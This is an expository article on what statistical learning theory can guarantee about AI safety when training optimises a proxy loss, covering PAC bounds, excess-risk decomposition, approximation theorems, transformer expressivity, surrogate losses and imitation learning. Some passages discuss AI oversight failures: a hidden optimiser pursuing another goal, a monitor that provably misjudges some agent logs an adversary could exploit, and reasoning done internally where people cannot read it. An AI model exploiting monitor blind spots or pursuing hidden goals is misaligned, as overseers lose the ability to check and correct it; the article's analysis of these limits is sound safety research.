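# What learning theory can guarantee about AI safety when the training loss is a proxy

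## The gap between training loss and deployed behaviour

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a program fitted to examples will also do well on new cases. In machine learning, instead of writing rules by hand, developers collect examples, choose a general form for the program (the model) and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers. The algorithm tries to lower the training loss, a number that measures how poor the model's outputs on the examples are. This number is close to what developers want from a spam filter, but it can be very different from what they want from a chatbot or a self-driving car. AI safety researchers therefore use learning theory to study how much a low training loss can guarantee about a system's behaviour once people use it.

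The proxy objective is the measurable loss or reward that training optimises. The intended objective, U, is how good the deployed behaviour is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can compute it. The specification gap is the difference between the two, which remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Most learning theory concerns only the proxy objective.

### Loss, risk and PAC guarantees

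A model receives an input, such as a photograph or the view from a car's cameras, and returns an output. The loss, L, is a rule that gives each output a number for how bad it was. The zero-one loss, for instance, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, while the squared loss of a temperature forecast is the square of the miss. Developers hold a finite training sample of n examples, and a model's average loss over that sample is its empirical risk. What they would like to be low is the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. In symbols, for a model h,

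R̂(h) = average of L over the n training examples,
R(h) = expected value of L over the distribution.

The distribution describes how often every kind of case occurs. Nobody knows it for any real task, so nobody can compute R(h) directly.

If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, the law of large numbers implies that its empirical risk converges to its population risk as n grows. This argument fails when the same data are used to choose the model. New York University's *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026), the opening lecture of a graduate course, gives an example with three data points. The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 1, and the sample contains the inputs 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A model that memorises the sample, answering 1 at those three points and 0 everywhere else, has an empirical risk of 0 but a population risk of 1.

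The usual protection is to restrict the search in advance to a hypothesis class, the set of all models the training procedure could output. If the class in the example contains only models that give the same answer to every input, the model with the lowest empirical risk always answers 1 and is always right. For a neural network, the class is every function the chosen architecture can compute with some setting of its adjustable numbers, or weights.

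A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, an error is at most ε. For a single model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between empirical and population risk by √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.014. If the model's average loss on the sample is 0.10, its population risk is between 0.086 and 0.114, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. When training picks the model from a class, the bound has to cover every model in the class at once, and it becomes looser as the class grows richer. For linear models with d parameters, the largest gap in the class is on average at most a constant times √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as much data.

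Any such guarantee holds only for the loss L that was averaged and the distribution that produced the sample, and it allows a chance δ that the sample was unlucky. A developer who holds one sample cannot tell whether it was unlucky. If the system later meets a different mix of cases, the guarantee no longer applies. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) notes that a PAC guarantee connects observed with unobserved examples under one loss and one distribution, and does not by itself establish that a low expected loss achieves the true purpose of the task.

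### Where excess risk comes from

Excess risk is how much worse a model's population risk is than the best possible. The standard way of breaking it up comes from Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. It needs four models. Let h\* be the best model of any kind, h_H the best model in the hypothesis class, ĥ the model in the class with the lowest empirical risk, and h̃ the model that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

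R(h̃) − R(h\*) = [R(h_H) − R(h\*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_H)] + [R(h̃) − R(ĥ)].

The intermediate values cancel, so the equation is true by construction. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over possible training samples. The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the class is limited. The second is the estimation error, which arises from minimising risk on a finite sample rather than on the population. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because the algorithm stops short of the exact minimum. A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, while more data lowers the estimation error.

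Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, works this through on an artificial problem. Points are spread evenly over a square. On one side of the diagonal, 90% are orange and the rest blue, and the proportions are reversed on the other side, so no classifier can have an error rate below 10%. The models are decision trees, which classify a point through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used to classify any point.

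| Tree depth | Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimisation error | Population risk of trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.121 |

With 1,024 examples, the trees of depth 4 do best. Deeper trees could come closer to the ideal, but there is too little data to identify the right one. With eight times as much data, the order reverses. Rosenberg could give these figures because he had written the distribution himself. For a real system, nobody knows h\* or h_H, so the decomposition is more useful for reasoning about errors than for measuring them.

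Bottou and Bousquet added the third term because computing time had become a limit on learning. Empirical risk only estimates population risk, so minimising it very precisely has little benefit, and a rough method that processes more examples in the same time can reach a lower population risk. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each single example, was among the best methods for reaching a low population risk even though it was among the worst at minimising empirical risk.

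### An error term that can be negative

The approximation and estimation errors cannot be negative, since h\* and h_H are by definition the best in their respective sets. The optimisation error can be. The model ĥ has the lowest *empirical* risk, but the third bracket compares *population* risks, and a model that fits the sample slightly worse may do better on fresh cases. Rosenberg teaches his students this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), which argues for a limit on how far developers should optimise general-purpose AI, nevertheless marks all three terms as nonnegative. It describes early stopping, the practice of halting training before it reaches the minimum, as an optimisation error that developers accept on purpose, although early stopping is the best-known way for the term to become negative.

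The reason is easiest to see in least squares, where the loss is the squared error. Stark and Steinberger (2025) observe in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that bias falls and variance rises as training goes on. Bias here is the systematic error of a model that has not yet learned the pattern, and variance is the model's sensitivity to chance features of its training sample. Their sum can be lowest partway through training, before the model reaches the exact minimum of the training loss.

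For yes-or-no classification, the difference between stopping early and training to convergence can be very large. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear classifier with more parameters than examples and a constant amount of noise in the labels. Its excess risk, measured by the training loss, goes to zero as the sample grows if training stops at the right moment, but grows without limit if training runs to convergence. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) measures error rates on two overlapping clusters of points with 10% of the labels flipped. With 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions, the error rate on new cases first fell during training, then rose again as the model approached a perfect fit. The paper also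 proves that in one family of problems, the excess error under early stopping falls like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of examples, so about 2.8 times the data halves it. For any linear classifier that fits the sample perfectly, the excess error falls no faster than 1/log n when the number of dimensions grows slightly faster than the sample, and halving that bound requires squaring the number of examples.

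These theorems cover only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, and their stopping time depends on the true answer, which a developer does not have and must approximate with held-out data. They still refute the claim that the third term is never negative. This only partly undermines Maier and colleagues' argument. Because h̃ belongs to the class, the estimation and optimisation errors cannot sum to less than zero, and in practice a trained model will almost never reach the ideal. But their claim that any single nonzero term keeps a model from its objective is false, because the estimation and optimisation errors can cancel. Reducing optimisation error also does not always improve a model, even when the model is judged only by the proxy objective.

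### What the formula leaves out

Each of the three terms in the decomposition is a difference between two values of R, which is an average of L. The intended objective U does not appear in any of them, so they cannot determine how well a model achieves U, even when all three are zero.

A natural proxy objective for a self-driving car is to imitate human drivers. The loss is lowest when the model assigns to each possible path the probability with which people take it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. If the hypothesis class and the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact, all three errors are zero, and the car rolls through stop signs exactly as often as people do. Maier and colleagues make the more general point that a bound on excess risk does not carry over to the developer's true goal, and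 that a model that is optimal by its loss can still fall arbitrarily far short of that goal.

A second kind of failure comes from rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two driving models, one better on wide open roads and the other better at rare hazards. They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented to show how the averaging works.

| | Loss on ordinary cases (99.9% of data) | Loss on hazards (0.1% of data) | Average loss |
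|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.1004 |
| Model B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.1099 |

Model A's average is 0.999 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.1004, and model B's is 0.999 × 0.11 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1099. Training selects A, although its loss on hazards is 50 times B's and anyone who cares mainly about collisions would choose B. Even if A did as badly as possible on every hazard, with a loss of 1, its average would rise only to 0.1009, still below B's. With the original losses, hazards would have to make up 2% of the data, twenty times their actual share, for the two averages to be equal.

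More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the two averages more precise. A PAC guarantee on the average does not reveal the problem either. A sample of 10,000 examples would contain about ten hazards. Hazards contribute 0.0005 to A's risk, and the guarantee worked out above for a sample of that size has a margin of 0.014, nearly thirty times as much.

The example does depend on a trade-off. If the class also contained a model with A's skill on ordinary roads and B's on hazards, its average would be 0.0999 and training would prefer it to both. Should that third model be the best possible, the decomposition does register A's failure, as an approximation error of 0.0005, or about half a percent of A's total loss. A developer who saw that figure would probably call the model finished. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own proposal, Aligned-PAC learning, gives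 hazards a separate requirement with its own pass mark.)

### From the training loss to deployment

A model may do well on its training loss and yet act unsafely in a different setting. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats this as a safety problem for AI systems in general and lists five ways it can happen: the inputs shift, an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt, the reward is misspecified, human oversight fails, or a hidden optimiser emerges, meaning that the model starts to run its own internal search in pursuit of some other goal. An ordinary PAC guarantee rules out none of them. The first two change the inputs the model receives, and an adversary needs only one bad input, however little it adds to the average loss. A misspecified reward or failed oversight means that L itself was wrong. A model with a hidden optimiser can have a low loss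 on every case in the training distribution.

Several separate gaps therefore lie between a low training loss and good behaviour in use. The hypothesis class must contain a model that behaves as intended. If developers can write down a loss but not easily minimise it, and train on a more convenient one instead, success on the substitute must bring success on the original. Training must then find a suitable model, although, as AISI notes, infinitely many functions match the training data and diverge elsewhere. Good results on the sample must hold for the population it came from, and then under deployment conditions, which may differ. If the reward is itself a model trained on human judgements, it must stay accurate while another model is optimised hard against it. Tests of the finished system must be able to catch the failures that matter. It may also be impossible to express U as a number,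 in which case the difficulty begins before there is any loss to minimise.

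## Which behaviours a model can represent

Training can return only a model from its hypothesis class, so it cannot produce a behaviour outside that class, however much data developers collect. For example, suppose an alarm should sound when two redundant sensors, each reading 0 or 1, disagree. A single artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right, because no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). If the four cases are equally common, the best single neuron is wrong a quarter of the time, an approximation error of 0.25 that more data cannot reduce. Adding a hidden layer, a row of neurons between input and output, removes the error. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, show that two hidden neurons and one output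 neuron compute the rule exactly.

### The universal approximation theorem

With enough hidden neurons, one hidden layer can come close to any continuous function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered neurons with a continuous activation function σ that tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. Let f be any continuous function on the cube of inputs whose d coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive tolerance. Then for some number m of neurons there are weights for which

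G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_mσ(w_m·x + θ_m)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x of the cube.

*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) extended the result to every continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function and to any closed and bounded set of inputs. Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that a continuous activation function works if and only if it is not a polynomial. This covers the popular ReLU function, max(0, t), which Hornik's result leaves out because it is unbounded. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree q is a polynomial of degree at most q, however many neurons there are.

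Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, found a mistake in the original proof. Cybenko assumed that step functions can approximate every bounded function on the whole number line, but they cannot approximate even a sine wave there. The proof has a short repair, although Wang doubts that it is easy to fix. When the inputs x come from a cube, w·x stays within a bounded interval, where step functions do approximate sines and cosines, and the rest of the proof requires nothing more. In any case, Hornik proved his more general theorem by a different argument.

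The theorem guarantees a close match only within the chosen region. The output of a single-input network of this kind levels off as the input grows, so a network that closely matches x² between 0 and 1 must eventually fall arbitrarily far below it. The theorem also doesn't cover training. Cybenko's and Hornik's proofs work by contradiction and produce neither the weights nor a method for finding them, although Hornik's abstract describes continuous mappings as something networks can learn.

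The guarantee is also weaker for yes-or-no decisions. The output of a continuous network cannot jump, so it must be wrong at some points near a boundary. Cybenko proved that the total volume of these points can be made arbitrarily small, but he noted that this result does not guarantee where they lie. For a single closed region, he could confine the errors to a thin band around it. A small volume of errors does not make a model safe if the errors fall on rare hazards.

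### How large the network must be

The simplest constructions divide the inputs into a grid. For a function of one variable whose slope never exceeds C, a network of about C/ε step-shaped neurons can approximate it to within ε. With d variables, a grid with cells of side δ needs on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. At δ = 0.1, that is ten billion neurons for ten variables and 10^100 for a hundred. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

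Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a class of functions that need far fewer. He wrote f as a combination of waves, multiplied the size of each wave by its frequency and added up the results. This total, the Barron norm ‖f‖, is small for functions without much fine, rapid variation. If it is finite, then for any distribution of inputs within distance r of the origin there is a network with m + 1 neurons whose mean squared error is at most

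4r²‖f‖² / m.

With r = 1 and ‖f‖ = 10, for instance, a mean squared error of 0.01 requires m = 40,000 neurons, and an error ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

The rate 1/m does not depend on the number of variables, so *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Barron's class with "breaking the curse of dimensionality". The dimension can still enter through the constant. The smallest ball around the origin that contains the unit cube has r² = d, and the norm may grow with d as well. Nobody can compute the Barron norm of a behaviour that nobody can write down, such as the ideal behaviour of a chatbot. The bound also limits only the average error, so a mean squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1 on one input in a hundred.

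For some functions, a network's depth, or number of layers, matters more than its number of neurons. Matus Telgarsky proved this in 2016 with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each time the tent is applied to its own output, the number of peaks doubles, and a deep network can do this once every few layers. In one case of the theorem, as Mukherjee and Talukdar state it, a ReLU network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons computes a function that no ReLU network with at most 20 layers and about a million neurons can match to an average error below 1/64. Telgarsky designed the function for the proof, but unlike Cybenko's result, his rules out every network of a given size.

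### What a transformer computes in one pass

Large language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. The usual softmax attention gives every available position some weight, but many proofs instead assume hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. One pass through the layers produces one new token. Theorists study what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as the input length, T tokens, grows.

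Which behaviours a model can represent depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in T. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Fixed-depth softmax transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰ with a constant number of bits, and only problems in TC⁰ with a number of bits proportional to log T. The proofs replace each layer with a small fixed-depth circuit and join these circuits. Averaging T numbers at the higher precision is the step that needs majority gates.

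AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority, so no constant-precision transformer of fixed depth can decide, for inputs of every length, whether more than half of the bits are ones. This limit has been proved without assuming any conjecture. Limits at the higher precision are less settled, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

Transformers with constant precision cannot compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd), and Michael Hahn proved this in 2020 for a form of hard attention. Softmax transformers can compute it if they have log T precision and their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) grow polynomially with T. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such models can compute everything in TC⁰, which includes parity. Careless statements of these limits are easy to find. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought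 Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes transformers as provably unable to compute parity at any scale.

It is also hard to say which precision assumption fits a real model. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, the longest input a model accepts. The base-2 logarithm of 256,000 is about 18, close to the 16 bits that many models use. The theorems also concern a fixed model on ever longer inputs, so they do not by themselves identify the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

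### What intermediate reasoning adds

A language model can also write intermediate tokens, known as chain-of-thought, and read them back before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the following results for decoders, the type of transformer that generates text.

| Reasoning tokens, for an input of T tokens | Bits of precision | Attention | What the model can solve |
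|---|---|---|---|
| Order log T | Constant | Softmax | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Order log T | Order log T | Softmax | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order T | Order log T | Averaging hard | Only problems solvable in time T² |
| Polynomial in T | Order log T | Averaging hard | Exactly the problems in P |

A few reasoning tokens therefore add little, but a polynomial number is enough to solve any problem in P. The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so each token records one step: the symbol written and the direction of movement. To recover the symbol at its current position on the tape, the transformer adds up the past movements to get that position, then retrieves the symbol it last wrote there.

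Current models use neither hard attention nor growing precision. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use softmax attention and need far less growth in precision. Their transformers round internal numbers to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of a chosen time limit. They can imitate any Turing machine up to that limit, and the number of tokens they need is proportional to the machine's steps plus the input length. However, depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so a longer computation may need a larger model. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions on short contexts even at 32 bits.

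They also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically replaced their reasoning with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain context length. Making the models without summaries larger helped, as the new theory predicts. Raising their precision from 16 to 32 bits, the older theory's remedy, made almost no difference. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that a transformer may be able to express a computation without being able to learn it, and that their result for simple pattern-recognition machines overestimates what training achieves.

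A proof that a task requires many consecutive steps does not show that people will be able to read those steps, because a model may carry them out internally. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers, can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in as many iterations as the chain has steps.

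### Existence and impossibility as safety evidence

An existence theorem can show that the hypothesis class contains a model with the intended behaviour. This requires the behaviour to be a definite function, which is doubtful if no single score can represent people's preferences. An impossibility theorem can show that no model of a given size can perform some task, which matters when a safety measure relies on that task.

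Suppose an AI agent repeatedly swaps five access keys among five users, and a second model, the monitor, reads a record of the T swaps to check who holds the master key at the end. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies this type of problem, in which a model must find the final state from a starting state and a list of changes. With swaps of five objects, the problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log T. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no fixed-depth monitor with log T precision can check records of every length in one pass.

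The monitor's designers can solve this problem in at least two ways. The monitor can write down the new state after each swap, which takes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the length of the log. Alternatively, its depth can grow with the logarithm of the maximum log length. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that this works for any system with a finite number of states. The network merges neighbouring changes in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, so a million swaps take about 20 rounds.

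An impossibility theorem of this sort shows only that the monitor errs on some logs. It does not give an error rate, so the monitor could still be right on almost every ordinary log, although an adversary who found a log it misjudges could exploit the error. Such a theorem also does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the limit applies to a single pass and not to a model that can write thousands of reasoning tokens or run a computer program.

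### Many models fit the same data

The sensor alarm also shows a drawback of a richer class, which is that it can contain both the right model and a wrong one with the same training loss. Suppose the training data contain only three of the four cases: no alarm for (0,0), and an alarm for (0,1) and (1,0). A single neuron that fits these three must also sound the alarm for (1,1), which is wrong. The network with a hidden layer can fit the three cases and correctly give no alarm for (1,1), but with different weights it can fit them equally well and sound the alarm.

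In general, suppose a class of models can fit any labels on n training inputs and k further inputs together. With two possible outputs, there are 2^k ways to label the further inputs, and for each one the class contains a model that gives those labels and also fits all the training data. So at least 2^k behaviours have an empirical risk of zero but differ on the further inputs. Only one of the 2^k labellings is right on all k inputs. With k = 100, about one in 65 quadrillion is right on at least 90.

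A network need not be large to represent a class this rich. Eric Baum proved in 1988 that a hidden layer of N/d neurons, rounded up, can split N points in d dimensions into any two groups, provided the points are in general position (no more than d of them on any one hyperplane). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so 20 hidden neurons are enough for 50,000 training images and 10,000 others in general position. Because the network can split the other 10,000 images in any way without changing how it groups the training images, at least 2^10,000 of the behaviours it can represent agree on the whole training set.

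Restricting the class does not solve the problem in general, because a class too small to fit arbitrary labels may also be too small to contain the intended behaviour, as the single neuron was. The count treats all 2^k behaviours alike, whereas a training algorithm is more likely to reach some solutions than others with the same loss, so the count does not mean that a trained model is probably bad.

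Existence results therefore support only one assumption used in later guarantees, that the class contains some acceptable model. Maier and colleagues argue that approximation error disappears only for infinitely large models, so some always remains in practice. The sensor alarm is a counterexample, since three neurons represent it with no error. A finite network can also approximate any continuous target on a bounded region to within any chosen tolerance. But that network may be too large to build, and a training run that reaches zero loss may still return an unacceptable model.

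## When a substitute loss is provably good enough

Even when the class contains an acceptable model, developers need a loss that an algorithm can minimise to find it. A spam filter should make few errors, which the zero-one loss counts. But a small change to the filter's weights usually changes none of its answers, so the algorithm can't use the zero-one loss to work out which changes would improve the filter. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, an easily optimised substitute for a known loss that is hard to optimise. In this setting, theorists can prove what a low surrogate loss guarantees about the original loss.

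### From surrogate loss to error rate

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the model's score s is its answer. The margin z is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Two common surrogates are

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z)
logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−z)).

Both are convex, which means that their graphs never curve downwards, and this makes them much easier to minimise.

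Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising a surrogate φ also minimises the error rate. Take a single input, and let η be the probability that its label is +1. A score of s has the expected surrogate loss

C(s) = ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

The better answer is +1 if η is above one half and −1 if it is below. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if forcing s to be zero or to have the wrong sign always raises the lowest achievable value of C. A convex loss meets this condition exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative.

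A loss can be convex and decreasing and still fail. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2z) for negative margins z and e^(−z) for positive ones. Because of the kink at zero, the best score for an input is exactly 0 whenever η, its probability of being positive, is between 1/3 and 2/3. Perfect training on this loss therefore cannot separate inputs that are positive 40% of the time from inputs that are positive 60% of the time. If the inputs are split evenly between the two kinds, the model gives them all the same answer and is wrong 50% of the time, when an error rate of 40% is possible.

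For a calibrated convex loss, a short calculation converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. The wrong answer to an input adds θ = |2η − 1| to the probability of error. With η = 0.9, for example, answering −1 is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so θ = 0.8. Among scores with the wrong sign, none has a lower expected surrogate loss than a score of 0. The wrong answer therefore adds at least

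ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C_min((1 + θ)/2)

to the surrogate loss, where C_min(η) is the lowest possible value of C. The function ψ is convex, so averaging over all inputs gives

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss.

For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1 and C_min = 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2 and C_min is the entropy of the label, which leads to ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)]. This is at least θ²/2. Hence

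excess error rate ≤ excess hinge loss,
excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

An excess hinge loss of 0.01 allows at most one percentage point of extra errors, while the same excess logistic loss allows about 14. To guarantee at most one percentage point, the excess logistic loss must fall to 0.00005. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no conversion better than ψ holds for every distribution. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, finds the same square-root behaviour for smooth losses in general, under mild conditions. A smooth loss can avoid this behaviour if it is exactly linear around zero, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) develops smooth losses with linear rates.

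The worst cases for the logistic loss have labels close to coin flips. In Rosenberg's artificial square, the more likely colour has a 90% probability everywhere, which makes θ 0.8, so the excess error is at most 2.2 times the excess logistic loss.

### When the class is too small

These inequalities compare a model with the best possible model of any kind. If the class does not contain that model, minimizing even a calibrated loss can produce a poor model. Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the input x a score of wx. Seven inputs in ten are x = 1, always labeled +1, and the rest are x = 10, always labeled −1. Any positive w is wrong on 30% of inputs and any negative w on 70%. But the average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, where it is 0.77, because a positive weight gives the inputs at 10 a large score with the wrong sign. Perfect training on the hinge loss therefore returns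 a model with a 70% error rate, more than twice the lowest in the class.

H-consistency bounds address this problem by comparing a model with the best in its own class, H. Zhong's thesis collects the bounds that he developed with Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Pranjal Awasthi. They typically have the form

excess error within H + gap₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss within H + gap_φ),

where Γ is an increasing function. Each gap is a minimisability gap: the lowest average loss of any one model in the class, minus the average loss if a different model from the class could handle each input. In the example, some weight achieves zero loss on either input alone, but no weight does so on both. The gap is therefore 0.77 for the hinge loss and 0.30 for the zero-one loss. With Γ(t) = t, the bound allows the trained model up to 0.47 more error than the best in its class, and the actual figure is 0.40.

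Both gaps are zero for realisable problems, in which the class contains a perfect model (*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, 2024), but they are usually positive for restricted classes (*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, 2025). Zhong writes that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap, because it depends on the unknown distribution. A developer can therefore use these bounds to compare surrogates, but usually cannot turn them into an error rate for a particular system.

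For some intended losses, the usual surrogates have no useful bound. Suppose an adversary may shift every input slightly, and the intended loss is 1 if any allowed shift causes an error. The natural surrogate is the largest value that a convex loss takes over the allowed shifts. Zhong proves that, under mild conditions, this surrogate has no non-trivial H-consistency bound. The ρ-margin loss has one for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, but it is not convex, which makes training harder.

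### Imitating a demonstrator

Nobody can write down a loss that captures a good chatbot answer, but people can write good answers for a model to imitate. The target is then a probability distribution P over the demonstrator's answers, and training fits the model's distribution Q to it. The usual loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's actual answer. Its expected excess over the lowest possible value is the KL divergence,

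KL(P‖Q) = average of ln(P/Q) over the demonstrator's answers,

in units called nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Developers cannot read it off the training loss, which also includes the unknown entropy of the demonstrator's answers.

Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

If the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over whole answers is 0.02 nats, the probability that an answer has any given property differs between them by at most 10 percentage points. For example, if the demonstrator gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers, the model gives it in at most 11%. The bound is tighter for something the demonstrator never does. A model that does it with probability q has a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − q), so 0.02 nats limits q to about 2%.

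Small errors per token can add up to a large divergence. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, where the preceding text comes from the demonstrator. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any outcome to 2.24, which is vacuous because no probability can change by more than 1. A limit of 10 percentage points would require 0.00002 nats per token. The model may still behave well, since the 10 nats could consist entirely of harmless differences in wording, but the log loss alone cannot establish that.

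### Errors that compound

In a long task, each action affects the situations the model meets next. Suppose a model imitates a driver who always acts the same way in a given situation, and it errs in a fraction ε of the situations the driver meets. Until its first mistake, the model meets the same situations as the driver, so the probability of any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the driver never went, such as halfway across a lane marking, and the training data contain no example of how to recover. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model can lose at most T in total, so its expected loss of reward is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 1% of the maximum reward for a task of 100 steps, 10% for 1,000 steps and 100% for 10,000.

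Ross and Bagnell analysed this quadratic growth in 2010 and, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), showed that it is unavoidable in general for a model with a given error rate per step, even in an environment with three states. One remedy, the Dagger algorithm, lets the model act during training while the demonstrator labels the situations it reaches. Its bound grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action with a small, fixed increase in loss.

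Foster and colleagues found that log-loss training can avoid growth with T without this extra supervision. Suppose the model learns from n complete demonstrations by choosing among N policies, or rules for selecting actions. If the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is one of the N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's expected loss of reward is at most

8R_max ln(2N/δ) / n,

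where R_max is the largest total reward for the task. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4% of R_max, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The lost reward is at most R_max times the probability that the model and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. They visit the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. Minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole runs, and a standard result on maximum likelihood limits the remaining distance to an amount proportional to ln(N/δ)/n. This is consistent with the 10-nat example, which held the error per token fixed. Under the theorem's conditions, the error over a whole run stays bounded, so the average error per step shrinks as runs get longer.

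The length of the task matters again if any of several conditions fails:

- If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R_max is T and the bound grows in proportion to T.
- If the model uses separate parameters for each step, ln N grows with T. Transformers avoid this by reusing their weights for every token.
- If the class does not contain the demonstrator, and even its best policy errs on a fraction ε of steps, training on the error rate per step leaves a term proportional to R_max × T × ε. Foster and colleagues remove the factor T for log-loss training by assuming that some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalises a model for almost ruling out something the demonstrator does.
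- If the demonstrator is random, as human writers are, the bound falls only like 1/√n. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow like T², even for algorithms that query the demonstrator during training.

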